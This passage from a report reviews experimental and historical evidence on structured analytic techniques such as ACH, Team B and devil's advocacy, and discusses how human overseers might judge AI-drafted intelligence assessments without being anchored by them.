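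The researchers suspected ACH's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, but only 5 of the 25 ACH users followed it, so it can't be most of the explanation. Another 19 added up the evidence on both sides, much as the untrained analysts did. The rating scale is a more likely cause. Converting percentages into five grades loses detail, and 20 of the 25 ACH users ended up with at least two tribes tied, compared with 3 of the 16 other analysts who ranked all four. Only one ACH user applied the grades consistently from one fact to the next.

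The trial tested ACH as newly trained analysts practise it, which may differ a good deal from ACH as Heuer wrote it. The analysts' version is probably more important to an agency deciding whether to make the technique compulsory. Dhami and colleagues mention an earlier study in which army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

The untrained group had instructions to consider the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, name the most diagnostic facts and explain why the other hypotheses were wrong. Fourteen of its members drew an ACH-style matrix unprompted. The test therefore compared a half-day course with a few sentences of good advice, and the group given the advice did at least as well. An overseer with an hour to spare can follow that advice.

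### Correcting and averaging the answers

Some of the analysts' error was easy to remove after they had finished. If a set of hypotheses covers every possibility and only one can be true, their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the officer at the border puts an attack at 50 per cent, a road project at 40 and a bluff at 25, which makes 115. The researchers adjust such figures to the closest set that adds up to 100, in this case by taking 5 points off each to get 45, 35 and 20.

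This correction cut the average error across both groups by 35 per cent, from 0.23 to 0.15. It helped the ACH users more, because their totals were further from 100 per cent, and it left the two groups about equally accurate. Dividing each probability by the total, which anyone can do on a phone, worked slightly better, cutting the error to 0.13.

The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 analysts, and the error fell to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original figure. Random numbers improve by almost as much, so the fall may not reflect the wisdom of crowds. Suppose a computer generates random probabilities for the four tribes and corrects them to total 100 per cent. One set might give the Acanda 60 per cent and the next might give them 5. Over many sets the high and low figures cancel, and the average for every tribe settles near 25 per cent. As we have seen, that answer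 has an error of only 0.135. Correcting and averaging therefore cuts the error of random answers from 0.33 to about 0.135, a fall of 59 per cent, although those answers contain no information about the tribes.

The analysts' average was still 4 or 5 points better than that, and its ranking of the tribes is stronger evidence that the analysts knew something. The ranking came closer to the correct one as the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, whereas averaging random answers did not improve it.

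Most of the reduction in error came from the first two or three analysts, and adding a fourth made no significant difference. An overseer with two colleagues might therefore get most of the benefit if all three answer separately, as these analysts did.

How much averaging helps also depends on the question, and the trial used only one question. Averaging cancels errors when some people's estimates are too high and others' are too low. If the man had certainly been a Conda, nobody could have overestimated the probability that he was a Conda or underestimated the probability that he belonged to another tribe, so averaging would not have reduced the average error.

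### When early evidence points the wrong way

An overseer who has read an AI system's draft already leans towards one answer. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, came closest to testing whether ACH helps people in that position, although their participants formed their first impression from early evidence rather than a finished draft. The researchers republished the study in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, so others often cite it as Lehner and colleagues.

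The participants were 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. They investigated a 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa. Nobody has conclusively established its cause. The three theories were that a sailor had rammed bags of gunpowder too hard into the gun, that static electricity had ignited them, or that a gun captain had planted a device. The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches. The first two batches favoured ramming and sabotage. The last two included evidence against both, so by the end static electricity was the best-supported theory. Twelve participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read, and the other twelve only read the evidence.

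After each batch, everyone divided 100 points among the theories to show their confidence. The researchers then checked whether people who favoured a theory also gave more weight to the next batch of evidence for it. The figures below are correlations between that confidence and that weight, so higher numbers mean more confirmation bias.

| Participants | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| No experience as analysts | 0.19 (7 people) | 0.77 (5 people) |
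| Experience as analysts | 0.30 (5 people) | 0.18 (7 people) |

ACH made a large and statistically significant difference to the beginners and none to the experienced analysts, who were less biased to start with. Many overseers, such as commanders and members of Congress, have never worked as analysts, so the beginners' result may be more relevant to them, but it comes from 12 people. Also, ACH users rated each item of evidence as they read it, while the others rated all 60 items at the end.

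ACH did less to reduce anchoring. After the last batch, both groups still gave ramming the most points, averaging 36 among ACH users and 43 among the others. Confidence in static electricity rose from 23 to 32 points among ACH users and fell slightly in the other group. This difference is in the right direction, but people's answers varied so much that it could be due to chance.

### Analysts who showed little bias

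Martha Whitesmith later tested the version of ACH that the British government teaches its intelligence agencies, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) note in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people saw the evidence. The possibility that a source was lying most influenced how credible people found the information.

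Some tests of ACH may have had disappointing results because the participants didn't have the bias it is meant to remove. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues in which 191 law students investigated a suspect and chose what evidence to collect. With or without ACH, the students asked more questions that could clear the suspect than could confirm guilt. Both groups also thought guilt less likely by the end. Only about a third of the students trained in ACH said they had used the matrix, so the experiment is a weak test of the method.

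The 2024 paper also reports a study of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. They compared two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence that the researchers had already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. The researchers chose the items so that each way of counting the evidence would produce a different pattern of answers. About 66 per cent of participants weighed the evidence on both sides, 19 per cent used only the supporting evidence, and 15 per cent used only the contrary evidence, as ACH recommends.

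In another pair of problems, the researchers changed how credible the evidence was. Almost everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer accordingly, but only a third of those who counted only the contrary evidence did. That second group had nine people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

This result is encouraging about the Dutch analysts, but it doesn't show whether they would treat an AI draft fairly, because they had no earlier answer to defend and the researchers had marked the evidence for them. In the USS Iowa study, participants showed bias when they rated the evidence themselves.

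The 2024 paper has a more practical finding about layout. The researchers gave 161 university students and staff the same information in one of three forms: a standard ACH matrix, a matrix with the hypotheses down the side and the evidence across the top, or a paragraph on each hypothesis. Only the people who saw the hypotheses down the side were significantly less likely to rely on supporting evidence alone. This may be because someone reading along a row sees everything about one hypothesis before starting on the next. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, but its participants were reading a matrix that someone else had filled in, as an overseer does with an AI system's matrix, and the layout is easy to change.

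### Evidence of uncertain quality

Intelligence officers rarely have exact percentages or know for certain that a source is telling the truth, so Karvetski and Mandel gave 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, six cases with vaguer evidence. In each case, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They had a police background check and claims from two informants, with reliability grades like those NATO uses, such as "fairly reliable" and "possibly true".

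These cases had no correct answers. But the participants had first said what probability they attached to each grade, so the researchers could calculate what each person should conclude from their own figures. ACH brought people no closer to those conclusions. Both groups were much too cautious. Their answers averaged 13 points from 50–50, when their own figures implied 33.

The six cases were three cases, each shown twice with the gang member and the street artist swapped. A consistent person would have swapped the probabilities too. ACH users' answers differed by an average of 22 points between the two versions, and the others' by 18, and the difference between the groups was borderline statistically significant. The results showed no sign that structure makes analysis more consistent, as defenders of ACH say it does.

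ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant who is as likely to be wrong as right should count for nothing, but in their matrices it counted for about a third as much as a claim that was certain to be true.

Karvetski and Mandel describe a related problem from an earlier experiment they ran with Daniel Irwin. When two clues always occurred together, so that the second added no information, ACH users tended to rate them as separate evidence. Making the overlap more obvious made this worse. Overseers may therefore overlook shared sources in an AI system's matrix even if the matrix lists them.

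In that experiment, participants gave probabilities before and after using ACH. When the researchers pooled the estimates, those made before ACH were more accurate, and the difference grew with group size. An agency that uses ACH should therefore collect everyone's estimates before they start on the matrix, and keep them.

### Structured techniques in real intelligence products

Laboratory tests can't show what happens when analysts choose a technique for a question they know well. For their 2016 RAND study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce instead read 63 actual intelligence products. Twenty-nine were CIA assessments and 14 were papers from the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint estimates, all from July 2014. The other 20 were papers from 2013 by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

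Only 18 of the 63 papers showed signs of a structured technique. Most of those used scenarios, and a few listed indicators or checked key assumptions. The reviewers did not identify ACH in any of them. Some analysts may have used it during their research without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, because almost all of those described their methods.

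The papers that used a structured technique covered more possible outcomes than those that didn't, which tended to assume that current trends would continue and in some cases relied on assumptions they never stated or questioned. This is the best evidence that structured techniques widen the range of possibilities in published intelligence. However, a scenario paper contains several outcomes almost by definition, and analysts may choose scenarios when they already know a question is open. Artner and colleagues called their work a pilot study and didn't check whether any of the papers proved right.

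In interviews, analysts often complained that structured techniques took too long, especially for short papers on tight deadlines. Advocates replied that using one early saves time later in editing and coordination. If AI does most of the drafting, analysts will probably complain more, because the technique will take up a larger share of their time on each paper.

### How defenders answer the experiments

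Defenders of ACH can cite one good result, from experiments published in 2000 in which Robert Folker taught structured hypothesis testing to analysts at US military intelligence centres. According to Artner and colleagues, the training markedly improved the analysts' accuracy on one of two problems and had little effect on the other.

They mainly argue that the experiments leave out the most important parts of ACH. The tasks were short, most people worked alone, and the researchers usually supplied the hypotheses. All of this is true of the British trial. The question named the four tribes, and 48 of the 50 analysts listed all of them, so Heuer's first step, identifying the possible hypotheses, could add almost nothing. If the greatest benefit of ACH is that it helps analysts think of a hypothesis they would otherwise miss, such as a bluff, an experiment that supplies the hypotheses can't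 measure that benefit.

Few experiments have tested that benefit directly. Dhami and colleagues review two studies of 27 junior engineers, in which ACH users didn't consistently generate more hypotheses than people using two other techniques. But the samples were very small, neither of the other techniques was really meant for testing hypotheses, and some of the comparison group may have used ACH. The RAND review is more encouraging, though it found no examples of ACH.

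The evidence on groups is just as limited. In one study, nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. All nine still showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger in groups whose members started out with similar beliefs. The study had no groups working without ACH, so it could not show whether ACH reduced the bias.

Dhami and colleagues reply that real problems are harder than their exercise because they involve unreliable sources and missing information, and that they see no reason why a technique that fails on an easy problem should succeed on a hard one. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because Heuer designed the matrix for people who can't keep all the evidence in their heads, and the exercise's 12 facts fit on one page. A matrix might be more useful with 200 reports. The USS Iowa study is a fairer test in this respect because it used 60 items, and its results were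 mixed.

The British trial gives some support to the defenders' remaining argument, that ACH leaves a useful record. The ACH users' work would have given a manager more to inspect. Of the 25 users, 23 listed all 12 facts, compared with 17 of the others, and many more ACH users than others tested their assumptions.

But the manager might not have been inspecting the analyst's real reasoning. Nine of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that didn't match their own revised matrices. In the other group, all 16 analysts whose working the researchers could follow reached conclusions that matched that working. Heuer tells analysts to make the decision themselves, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, but the analyst should write down why they overruled the matrix.

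Written reasons seem to help. In another small study that Dhami and colleagues describe, 20 students used either ordinary ACH or a version that also asked for their arguments and prompted them with critical questions. Those who used the second version stated their assumptions more explicitly, and their reasoning was easier to repeat. An overseer would most like to know whether seeing an analyst's matrix helps a second person catch mistakes, but none of these experiments tested that.

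### ACH after an AI system's answer

No published experiment appears to have tested ACH with people who had first read an AI system's answer. Recent work on ACH and AI deals with other questions. Zhong and colleagues tested how well models use the technique, and Vink and colleagues demonstrated their software with worked examples and interviews. *Analytic Abduction* (2026) proposes a formal framework but reports no trial of it. The framework is for people and AI systems that need to keep several explanations open, and it sets explicit conditions for when to commit to one, which ACH leaves to the analyst.

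The older experiments support two opposite guesses about what happens when an overseer completes an ACH matrix after reading an AI system's draft. Rating the evidence row by row might help the overseer notice that the reports behind the AI system's conclusion are not very diagnostic, since ACH users in the British trial were good at judging diagnosticity. Or the overseer might rate each report with the conclusion already in mind and produce a matrix that agrees with it, much as people in the USS Iowa study gave more weight to evidence for the theory they already favoured. Until someone runs the experiment, it would be unwise to count such a matrix as an independent check.

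A useful experiment would give overseers a set of AI assessments, some of them wrong, and leave the true explanation out of a few. One group would use ACH, another would get the short instructions from the British trial, and a third would decide without either. The researchers would measure how often each group rejected wrong assessments, how often it rejected right ones, and how long it took.

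## Team B and other rival assessments in practice

Experiments on ACH and devil's advocacy leave out the budgets, reputations and politics that surround a real intelligence estimate. Historical cases include these factors but have no comparison group. The best documented case is the Team B exercise of 1976, in which three panels used the US agencies' own secret data to write rival assessments of Soviet nuclear forces.

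### Why the president's advisers wanted a rival reading

Every year the agencies produced a joint forecast, called a National Intelligence Estimate, of the Soviet forces that could strike the United States. These forecasts had been badly wrong in both directions. Raymond Garthoff recounts in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that in December 1957 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but it had four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, and it had 1,371.

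The second kind of error worried the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that outsiders do a "competitive analysis". Henry Kissinger told Ford that the board was exaggerating a bit but that the estimates could be improved, according to a note in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine the next estimate. The board did so, found weaknesses, and proposed a competitive analysis again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had since replaced Colby, agreed.

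The Harvard historian Richard Pipes, who led the most controversial panel, gives another reason in *Team B* (Pipes, 1986). He quotes a board official's view that the CIA's study of its own past record was so damning that Bush had no choice.

### The rules

The board and the CIA agreed a procedure, which Leo Cherne, in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, set out for Bush. It worked like this:

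1. The regular analysts, or "A Team", and three "B Teams" would have the same data and the same deadline, and would write their drafts separately.
2. They would exchange drafts only when all of them were complete.
3. Each B Team would meet the A Team to defend its use of the evidence. Neither side was to seek a compromise.
4. Both sides could then revise their own drafts and comment in writing on the other's.
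5. The heads of the agencies would discuss everything, and selected readers would receive the official estimate together with the rival drafts and the comments.
6. A panel of senior readers would review the experiment.

These rules are good by the standards of later research because they gave everyone the facts, kept the first drafts separate and preserved the disagreements.

The drafts were less independent than the rules suggest. The CIA's minutes, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), show that members of the objectives panel agreed to bring criticisms of the official estimates to their second meeting, about three weeks before drafting began. They had not seen the A Team's new draft, but they started from the earlier estimates.

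### The three panels

The air defence panel studied whether the Soviet Union could stop American bombers flying at low altitude. One member, Jim Drake, thought the defences could probably limit the bombers getting through to 10 or 15 per cent of the force. But Drake and his colleague Charles Lerch said that there was too much data to evaluate in the time available, and that even the agencies had not analysed all of it thoroughly.

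The accuracy panel had the opposite problem. It wanted to know how close the newest Soviet missiles would land to their targets, which depends heavily on guidance. Roland Herbst, who spoke for the panel, believed Soviet instruments were better than the official estimate assumed. He also said no data existed on the guidance systems of the SS-18 and SS-19, the two largest of the new missiles.

Pipes's panel had the broadest subject, Soviet objectives. Its members and advisers included Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence; Paul Wolfowitz, then a young arms control official; and General Daniel Graham, who had tried devil's advocacy on Colby's staff. Pipes took only two names from the CIA's list. He chose the others on the premise that Soviet leaders did not separate nuclear weapons from political aims, and his panel later reached a similar conclusion.

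The panel's task had also narrowed. In his letter, Cherne had called for "possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments". But according to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the study was to determine whether the data could reasonably support a "more threatening" view. There was no fourth panel to consider whether the data could support a less threatening one. Pipes recalls officials telling him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. The panel's members agreed at their first meeting to write a "lawyer's brief".

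The panel's members still disagreed on some points. At one meeting Graham said the Soviet Union was building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. General John Vogt replied that the Soviets would rather avoid war and wanted forces strong enough to make the United States reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Pipes says the members nearly had to write separate majority and minority statements. But both generals thought the threat was serious, so their argument did little to test whether the panel was too pessimistic.

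In its finished report, Team B accused the intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. In the excerpts in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B*, the panel argues that Soviet leaders had concluded they could fight and win a nuclear war. The panel also saw a possible short-term threat peaking between about 1980 and 1983.

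### What the Senate found

The two sides met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), found that the meetings on technical questions went best, with give and take between the two sides. The air defence and accuracy panels "clearly made a constructive contribution". The meetings on Soviet objectives were more controversial and settled less.

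The committee thought outside review was legitimate and would have improved past estimates. Its main criticism was that the objectives panel represented only one segment of expert opinion, so its membership predetermined the outcome. The panel had also spent a lot of its effort attacking much earlier estimates, although it was supposed to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

The agencies made mistakes too. They sent relatively junior specialists to debate prestigious and articulate opponents, so the debates tested confidence and rank as well as evidence. They also let others cast them as "doves", although their analysts held a wide range of views. The official estimate discussed Soviet objectives too briefly to be useful, which left it open to fair criticism from Pipes's panel.

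Leaks did further damage. *The New York Times* reported on 26 December 1976 that the panel had completely reversed the official estimate. The committee said this claim was wrong, but it could not establish who had leaked. The minutes show that on 2 December Pipes's panel had discussed how to get its report declassified, and that Wolfowitz feared selective leaks would discredit it.

The committee recommended more competing analysis, done by panels with a broad range of views and under closer supervision. It did not try to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union.

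### Three senators and Pipes disagree

Senator Gary Hart went further than the committee, calling the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the military services and the State Department already took part in the estimates and could record dissents. He thought choosing outsiders with known opinions had stifled balanced views instead of encouraging dissent.

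Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the choice of Team B's members, arguing that it made sense to pick people who had disagreed with past estimates if the aim was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. A similar panel in 1962, he said, would have consisted of people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. This is a good argument for including dissenters, but it depends on the critics knowing the direction of the next error, and the agencies had erred in opposite directions in the 1950s and 1960s.

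Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. He wanted separate teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence. Moynihan also proposed judging each side by how well it had predicted and explained events.

Pipes's defence, published in the magazine *Commentary*, rests partly on procedure. He says the CIA, not the board, recruited the panels, and that officials let him decide how far to inquire. But the Senate committee found that board members had taken an active part in choosing the teams.

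Pipes also argued, more strongly, that counting missiles cannot reveal what they are for, so analysts always bring in some theory of the owner's motives. He compared this to someone buying a knife, where it matters whether the buyer is a chef or the leader of a street gang. He thought the CIA's analysts had unknowingly attributed American motives to the Soviets and ignored what Soviet officers wrote for each other. He was right that the analysts needed a theory, but his panel needed one too, and its choice of theory needed testing just as much.

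### How accurate were the missiles?

Wallop's question is easier to answer now that Soviet records are available. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defence adviser to the Soviet Communist Party's leadership, to compare American estimates with Soviet data.

The usual measure of accuracy is the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile. The figures below are in metres:

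| Soviet missiles | US estimate before Team B | US estimate after Team B | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First missiles with separately aimed warheads, in service from 1974–75 | 470 | About 400 | 650–700 |
| Improved versions, in service from 1979 | 280 | 220–280 | 350–430 |

The official estimate already overstated the first group's accuracy by 180 to 230 metres, and the revision after Team B increased the error to between 250 and 300 metres. The accuracy panel had therefore argued for a change in the wrong direction. The Senate committee praised the panel's constructive exchanges, but discussion between well-informed people could not make up for the missing data on guidance systems.

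These distances mattered because the main American fear was a surprise attack on the silos that held the country's Minuteman missiles. Suppose a warhead destroys a silo if it lands within 400 metres. If misses scatter in the usual bell-curve pattern around the target:

Chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((400 / accuracy in metres)²)

A warhead with an accuracy of 400 metres has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and one with an accuracy of 700 metres has a chance of about 20 per cent. Using two warheads raises the chances to 75 and 36 per cent, if their errors are independent and neither fails. The real lethal distance depends on the warhead and the silo, but in this example a difference of a few hundred metres in accuracy can determine whether an attack is devastating or leaves most of the silos standing.

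In 1981 the agencies estimated that a well-executed Soviet attack could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos. By Podvig's calculation, the Soviet Union did not reach that capability until 1991, and then only barely. The "window of vulnerability", a period in which the Soviet Union could supposedly exploit this weakness, did not exist.

Podvig and Garthoff differ on how much of the error Team B caused. Podvig writes that the change from 470 to 400 metres followed the panel's challenge. Garthoff attributes the error to missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978, which seemed to go better than American analysts had expected. The tests involved the improved missiles, so they explain the second row of the table better than the first.

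The air defence panel's findings are harder to check because American bombers never attacked the Soviet Union. Garthoff describes the Soviet defences as extensive but ineffective against American strategic bombers, which counts against Drake's estimate. But this is one historian's judgment and much weaker evidence than the missile records.

### What did Soviet leaders want?

The objectives panel was least accurate on the claims that are easiest to check. According to Garthoff, it expected the Soviet Union to have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also expected a mobile missile-defence system, which never appeared. It saw no sign that the civilian economy was limiting Soviet strategic forces and thought such limits unlikely in the foreseeable future. But in 1982 CIA analysts concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 per cent a year since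 1976, and that spending on weapons had hardly grown at all.

Soviet intentions are harder to judge. Podvig shows that the Soviet Union spent heavily on hardened silos, mobile missiles and early-warning radars, and argues that it wanted to be able to retaliate after an attack. Pipes's panel had seen some of the same programmes, but in September 1976 its members generally agreed that hardening showed a determination to survive and win a war. Hardening does little to show which reading is right, because a state would want its missiles to survive whether it planned to retaliate or planned to strike first and expected a reply.

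In the late 1970s, the Soviet Union was developing a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate. It apparently considered deploying the warhead but didn't. A state that urgently wanted to destroy American silos would probably have gone ahead. Interviews with former Soviet officials support the same conclusion. They indicate that by the late 1960s the Soviet side accepted that nuclear forces had a deterrent role, according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Officials speaking after the Cold War had reasons to present themselves as peaceful, so the records of what the Soviet Union built and cancelled deserve more weight than the interviews.

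The panel also misused missing evidence. The agencies had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way of detecting submarines without using sound, and Garthoff says the panel treated this as ominous. Heuer's advice about India, to ask whether an adversary could be hiding something, is sensible. But finding no evidence of a programme has to lower the probability that it exists if finding some would have raised it. For example, if analysts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a programme exists, and a 40 per cent chance that they would have seen signs of it if it did, then seeing none lowers the probability to 13 per cent. Good concealment makes the fall smaller.

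Garthoff concludes that almost all of the panel's criticisms of the 1976 estimate were wrong. He was not neutral, because he had publicly criticised similar views of Soviet intentions in the 1970s, and he accepts that the debate over what Soviet leaders believed can't be fully resolved. The panel was right that earlier estimates had been too low. Mirror-imaging was partly to blame, since analysts in the 1960s had wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders would settle for fewer missiles than the United States had. But recognising mirror-imaging didn't make the panel's own forecasts any better.

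The 1976 estimate already included a more accurate alternative, a dissent by the State Department's intelligence bureau. The bureau doubted that Soviet leaders expected their strategic position to improve enough over the next ten years to change their behaviour much, and denied that they saw a war-winning capability as a practical objective. This dissent came from the ordinary estimating process that Team B was supposed to correct.

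### The influence of Team B

Pipes's view spread quickly. Moynihan wrote in 1978 that the idea of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy" in about a year. Podvig thinks the panel influenced later estimates of Soviet intentions, while Garthoff thinks it had little direct effect beyond encouraging the military agencies and making some CIA statements more cautious. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Team B* (2012), calls the exercise the turning point between estimates that were too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s.

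Concern about vulnerable silos helped justify new American weapons, including the MX missile. No one can say how much of this was due to Team B, because Soviet forces were in fact growing and some of its members were also campaigning publicly against arms control. Pipes joined the National Security Council staff in 1981. A rival assessment can evidently have considerable influence even when it is mostly wrong.

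An overseer could easily repeat the panel's mistake with an AI system. If the overseer asks for the strongest case that the forty trucks mean an attack, the system will write one whether or not the evidence supports it. The overseer should also ask for the strongest case for a harmless explanation, or start with an open question.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They wrote the estimate in less than three weeks because members of Congress wanted it before voting on whether to authorise war. The Senate intelligence committee's 2004 inquiry found that the agencies shared such a strong presumption about Iraq that they did not use their formal methods of challenging it, such as red teams and devil's advocates.

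The intelligence agencies did produce a partial alternative assessment of Iraq's nuclear programme through their ordinary work. The State Department's intelligence bureau, which had also dissented in 1976, saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department's specialists doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for enriching uranium. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

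The dissenters were therefore right about the nuclear programme, but the State Department accepted the claims about chemical and biological weapons, which were also false. The agencies based their judgment that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories almost entirely on one informant, known as Curveball, who had invented his story. A rival panel with the same files might well have believed him too.

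The dissents made little difference, and Congress authorised the war within two weeks of the estimate. The Senate inquiry criticised the public version for removing caveats and the names of dissenting agencies. These omissions gave citizens even less chance than members of Congress to weigh the dissenting views.

### Israel's devil's advocates

Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel. After the Agranat Commission criticised this fixed assumption, military intelligence set up a small devil's advocate unit, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". In a 2007 Brookings Institution paper, Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, described the unit as a group of experienced and respected officers whose memos went to the head of military intelligence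 and all major decision-makers. Formally, it had the access and prestige that many devil's advocates lack.

By 2023 the prevailing assumption was that Israel had deterred Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, from starting a major war. According to Israeli press reports, the unit warned senior officers in the weeks before 7 October that this assumption might be wrong. Hamas then attacked, killing about 1,200 people. The unit seems to have been right to question the assumption, but the reports describe a warning about Hamas's intentions, not a forecast of the raid itself.

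A sincere dissenter came closer. *The New York Times* reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan for such a raid more than a year in advance. In July 2023 a signals intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The Israeli army's own inquiry, which it summarised in February 2025, likewise found that officers had considered the plan unrealistic. The alternative assessment had evidence behind it and reached people who could have acted, but they did not change their minds.

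### The house in Abbottabad

By 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled house in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but had no photograph or recording to prove that Osama bin Laden lived there. Before President Obama decided on a raid, a red team under Michael Leiter, head of the National Counterterrorism Center, reviewed the case. The raid found bin Laden in the house. No official inquiry has covered the review in detail, so most of what is public about it comes from interviews and memoirs.

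Some CIA analysts put the chance that bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound as high as 95 per cent, while red team estimates went as low as 40. He was there, so the 95 per cent estimate gets a Brier score of 0.0025, far better than the 0.36 for the 40 per cent estimate (lower is better). But a single event can't show that 40 per cent was unreasonable, because things with a 40 per cent chance happen often.

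Obama clearly heard the doubts. A few days after the raid, he told *60 Minutes* that it had been "a 55/45 situation", well below the CIA's most confident figure. He had ordered the raid anyway, and might have done the same without the review.

### Why these cases don't give a success rate

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often challengers are right, because people remember them for ending in a war, a massacre or a famous raid. There is rarely an inquiry when a devil's advocate wrongly questions a sound estimate and nothing dramatic follows. Agencies may also keep their successes secret.

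Suppose a unit challenged 200 assessments over ten years and was right about 10 of them. If historians studied only the three worst surprises, and the unit had warned of two, it would appear to be right 67 per cent of the time, although only 5 per cent of its challenges were right. The share of disasters it warned of matters to someone deciding whether to keep the unit, and the share of its warnings that came true matters to someone reading its latest memo, but the public record provides neither figure for real units.

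Even a complete list would not show what would have happened otherwise. American leaders might have invaded Iraq even after reading a better estimate, and American fears of Soviet missiles would probably have grown even without Team B. It is also hard to decide who was right when a panel correctly diagnoses old errors and then makes new ones, as Team B did.

These cases provide better evidence of how rival assessments fail than of how often they fail. They show, for example, that biased selection can spoil an exercise with good rules, which no laboratory study of students would have revealed. To measure a success rate, an agency would have to randomly choose which assessments to challenge, record both sides' estimates and score all of them, including the routine ones.

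### When decision-makers ignore a correct alternative

In Iraq and Israel, and to some extent in 1976, someone had a better answer, but it did not change the outcome. The people who ignored it had to decide before anyone knew which warning was correct, and ignoring warnings is often reasonable, though some of them do deserve blame.

Suppose a devil's advocate sends a commander 50 warnings of attack a year, of which 2 are right. A commander who ignores them all will be right 48 times, but whether that is wise depends on how much is lost through each kind of mistake. Suppose a successful surprise attack causes a loss of 100 units, which a precaution would prevent completely. If each precaution uses 1 unit, acting on every warning uses 50 units a year, much less than the 200 lost in two attacks. If each precaution uses 30 units, because it means calling up the reserves, acting on every warning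 uses 1,500 units, and ignoring them all loses less.

In general, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of attack is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. A 4 per cent chance is easily enough to justify an extra reconnaissance flight, but usually not enough to justify mobilising an army. A challenger should therefore propose a precaution proportionate to the doubt. A general who believes Hamas is deterred would have to give up that theory to accept that it may not be, but can put two more companies on the fence this week while still believing it.

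Leaders who have already chosen a policy have little use for an estimate that undermines it and may welcome one that supports it. This probably helps explain why Team B had more influence than the State Department's dissent. Before reading the challenge, the overseer can at least write down what evidence would change the decision. If the challenger then supplies that evidence, the overseer has to act on it or explain in the file why not.

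AI may make the problem of ignored warnings worse. When a senior officer spends several weeks on a challenge, that effort suggests somebody thought the question was important. This signal is lost when a system attaches a rival assessment to every report, and busy readers will probably learn to skip the assessments. An agency could reduce this risk by showing the overseer only the challenges that would change the decision if right, and keeping the rest on file for scoring.

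## Judging after seeing an AI's answer

The Team B panels finished their drafts before they saw the other side's, but an overseer with an AI assistant will usually read the assistant's answer first and then decide whether to believe it. Psychologists have studied how a first answer influences people's judgment for fifty years, but the recent experiments on AI advice mostly involve doctors. Doctors are a reasonable comparison because symptoms, like forty trucks, can fit several explanations. However, the cases in these experiments have agreed answers, and nobody is trying to deceive the doctor.

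### Two explanations of anchoring

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described anchoring in 1974, thought people start from the number they have seen and adjust it, but stop too soon. On this account, the officer who reads "80 per cent" tries 75, then 70, and stops at 65 because it no longer looks wrong. The officer never gets as far as 30, which might also have looked reasonable.

Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed instead that the number affects which evidence comes to mind. To decide whether 80 is too high, the officer imagines that an attack is coming, which brings to mind the reports consistent with an attack, such as those on the field hospital and the cancelled leave. The officer still has those reports in mind when making an estimate, but has not thought of the report about cement, which is in the same file.

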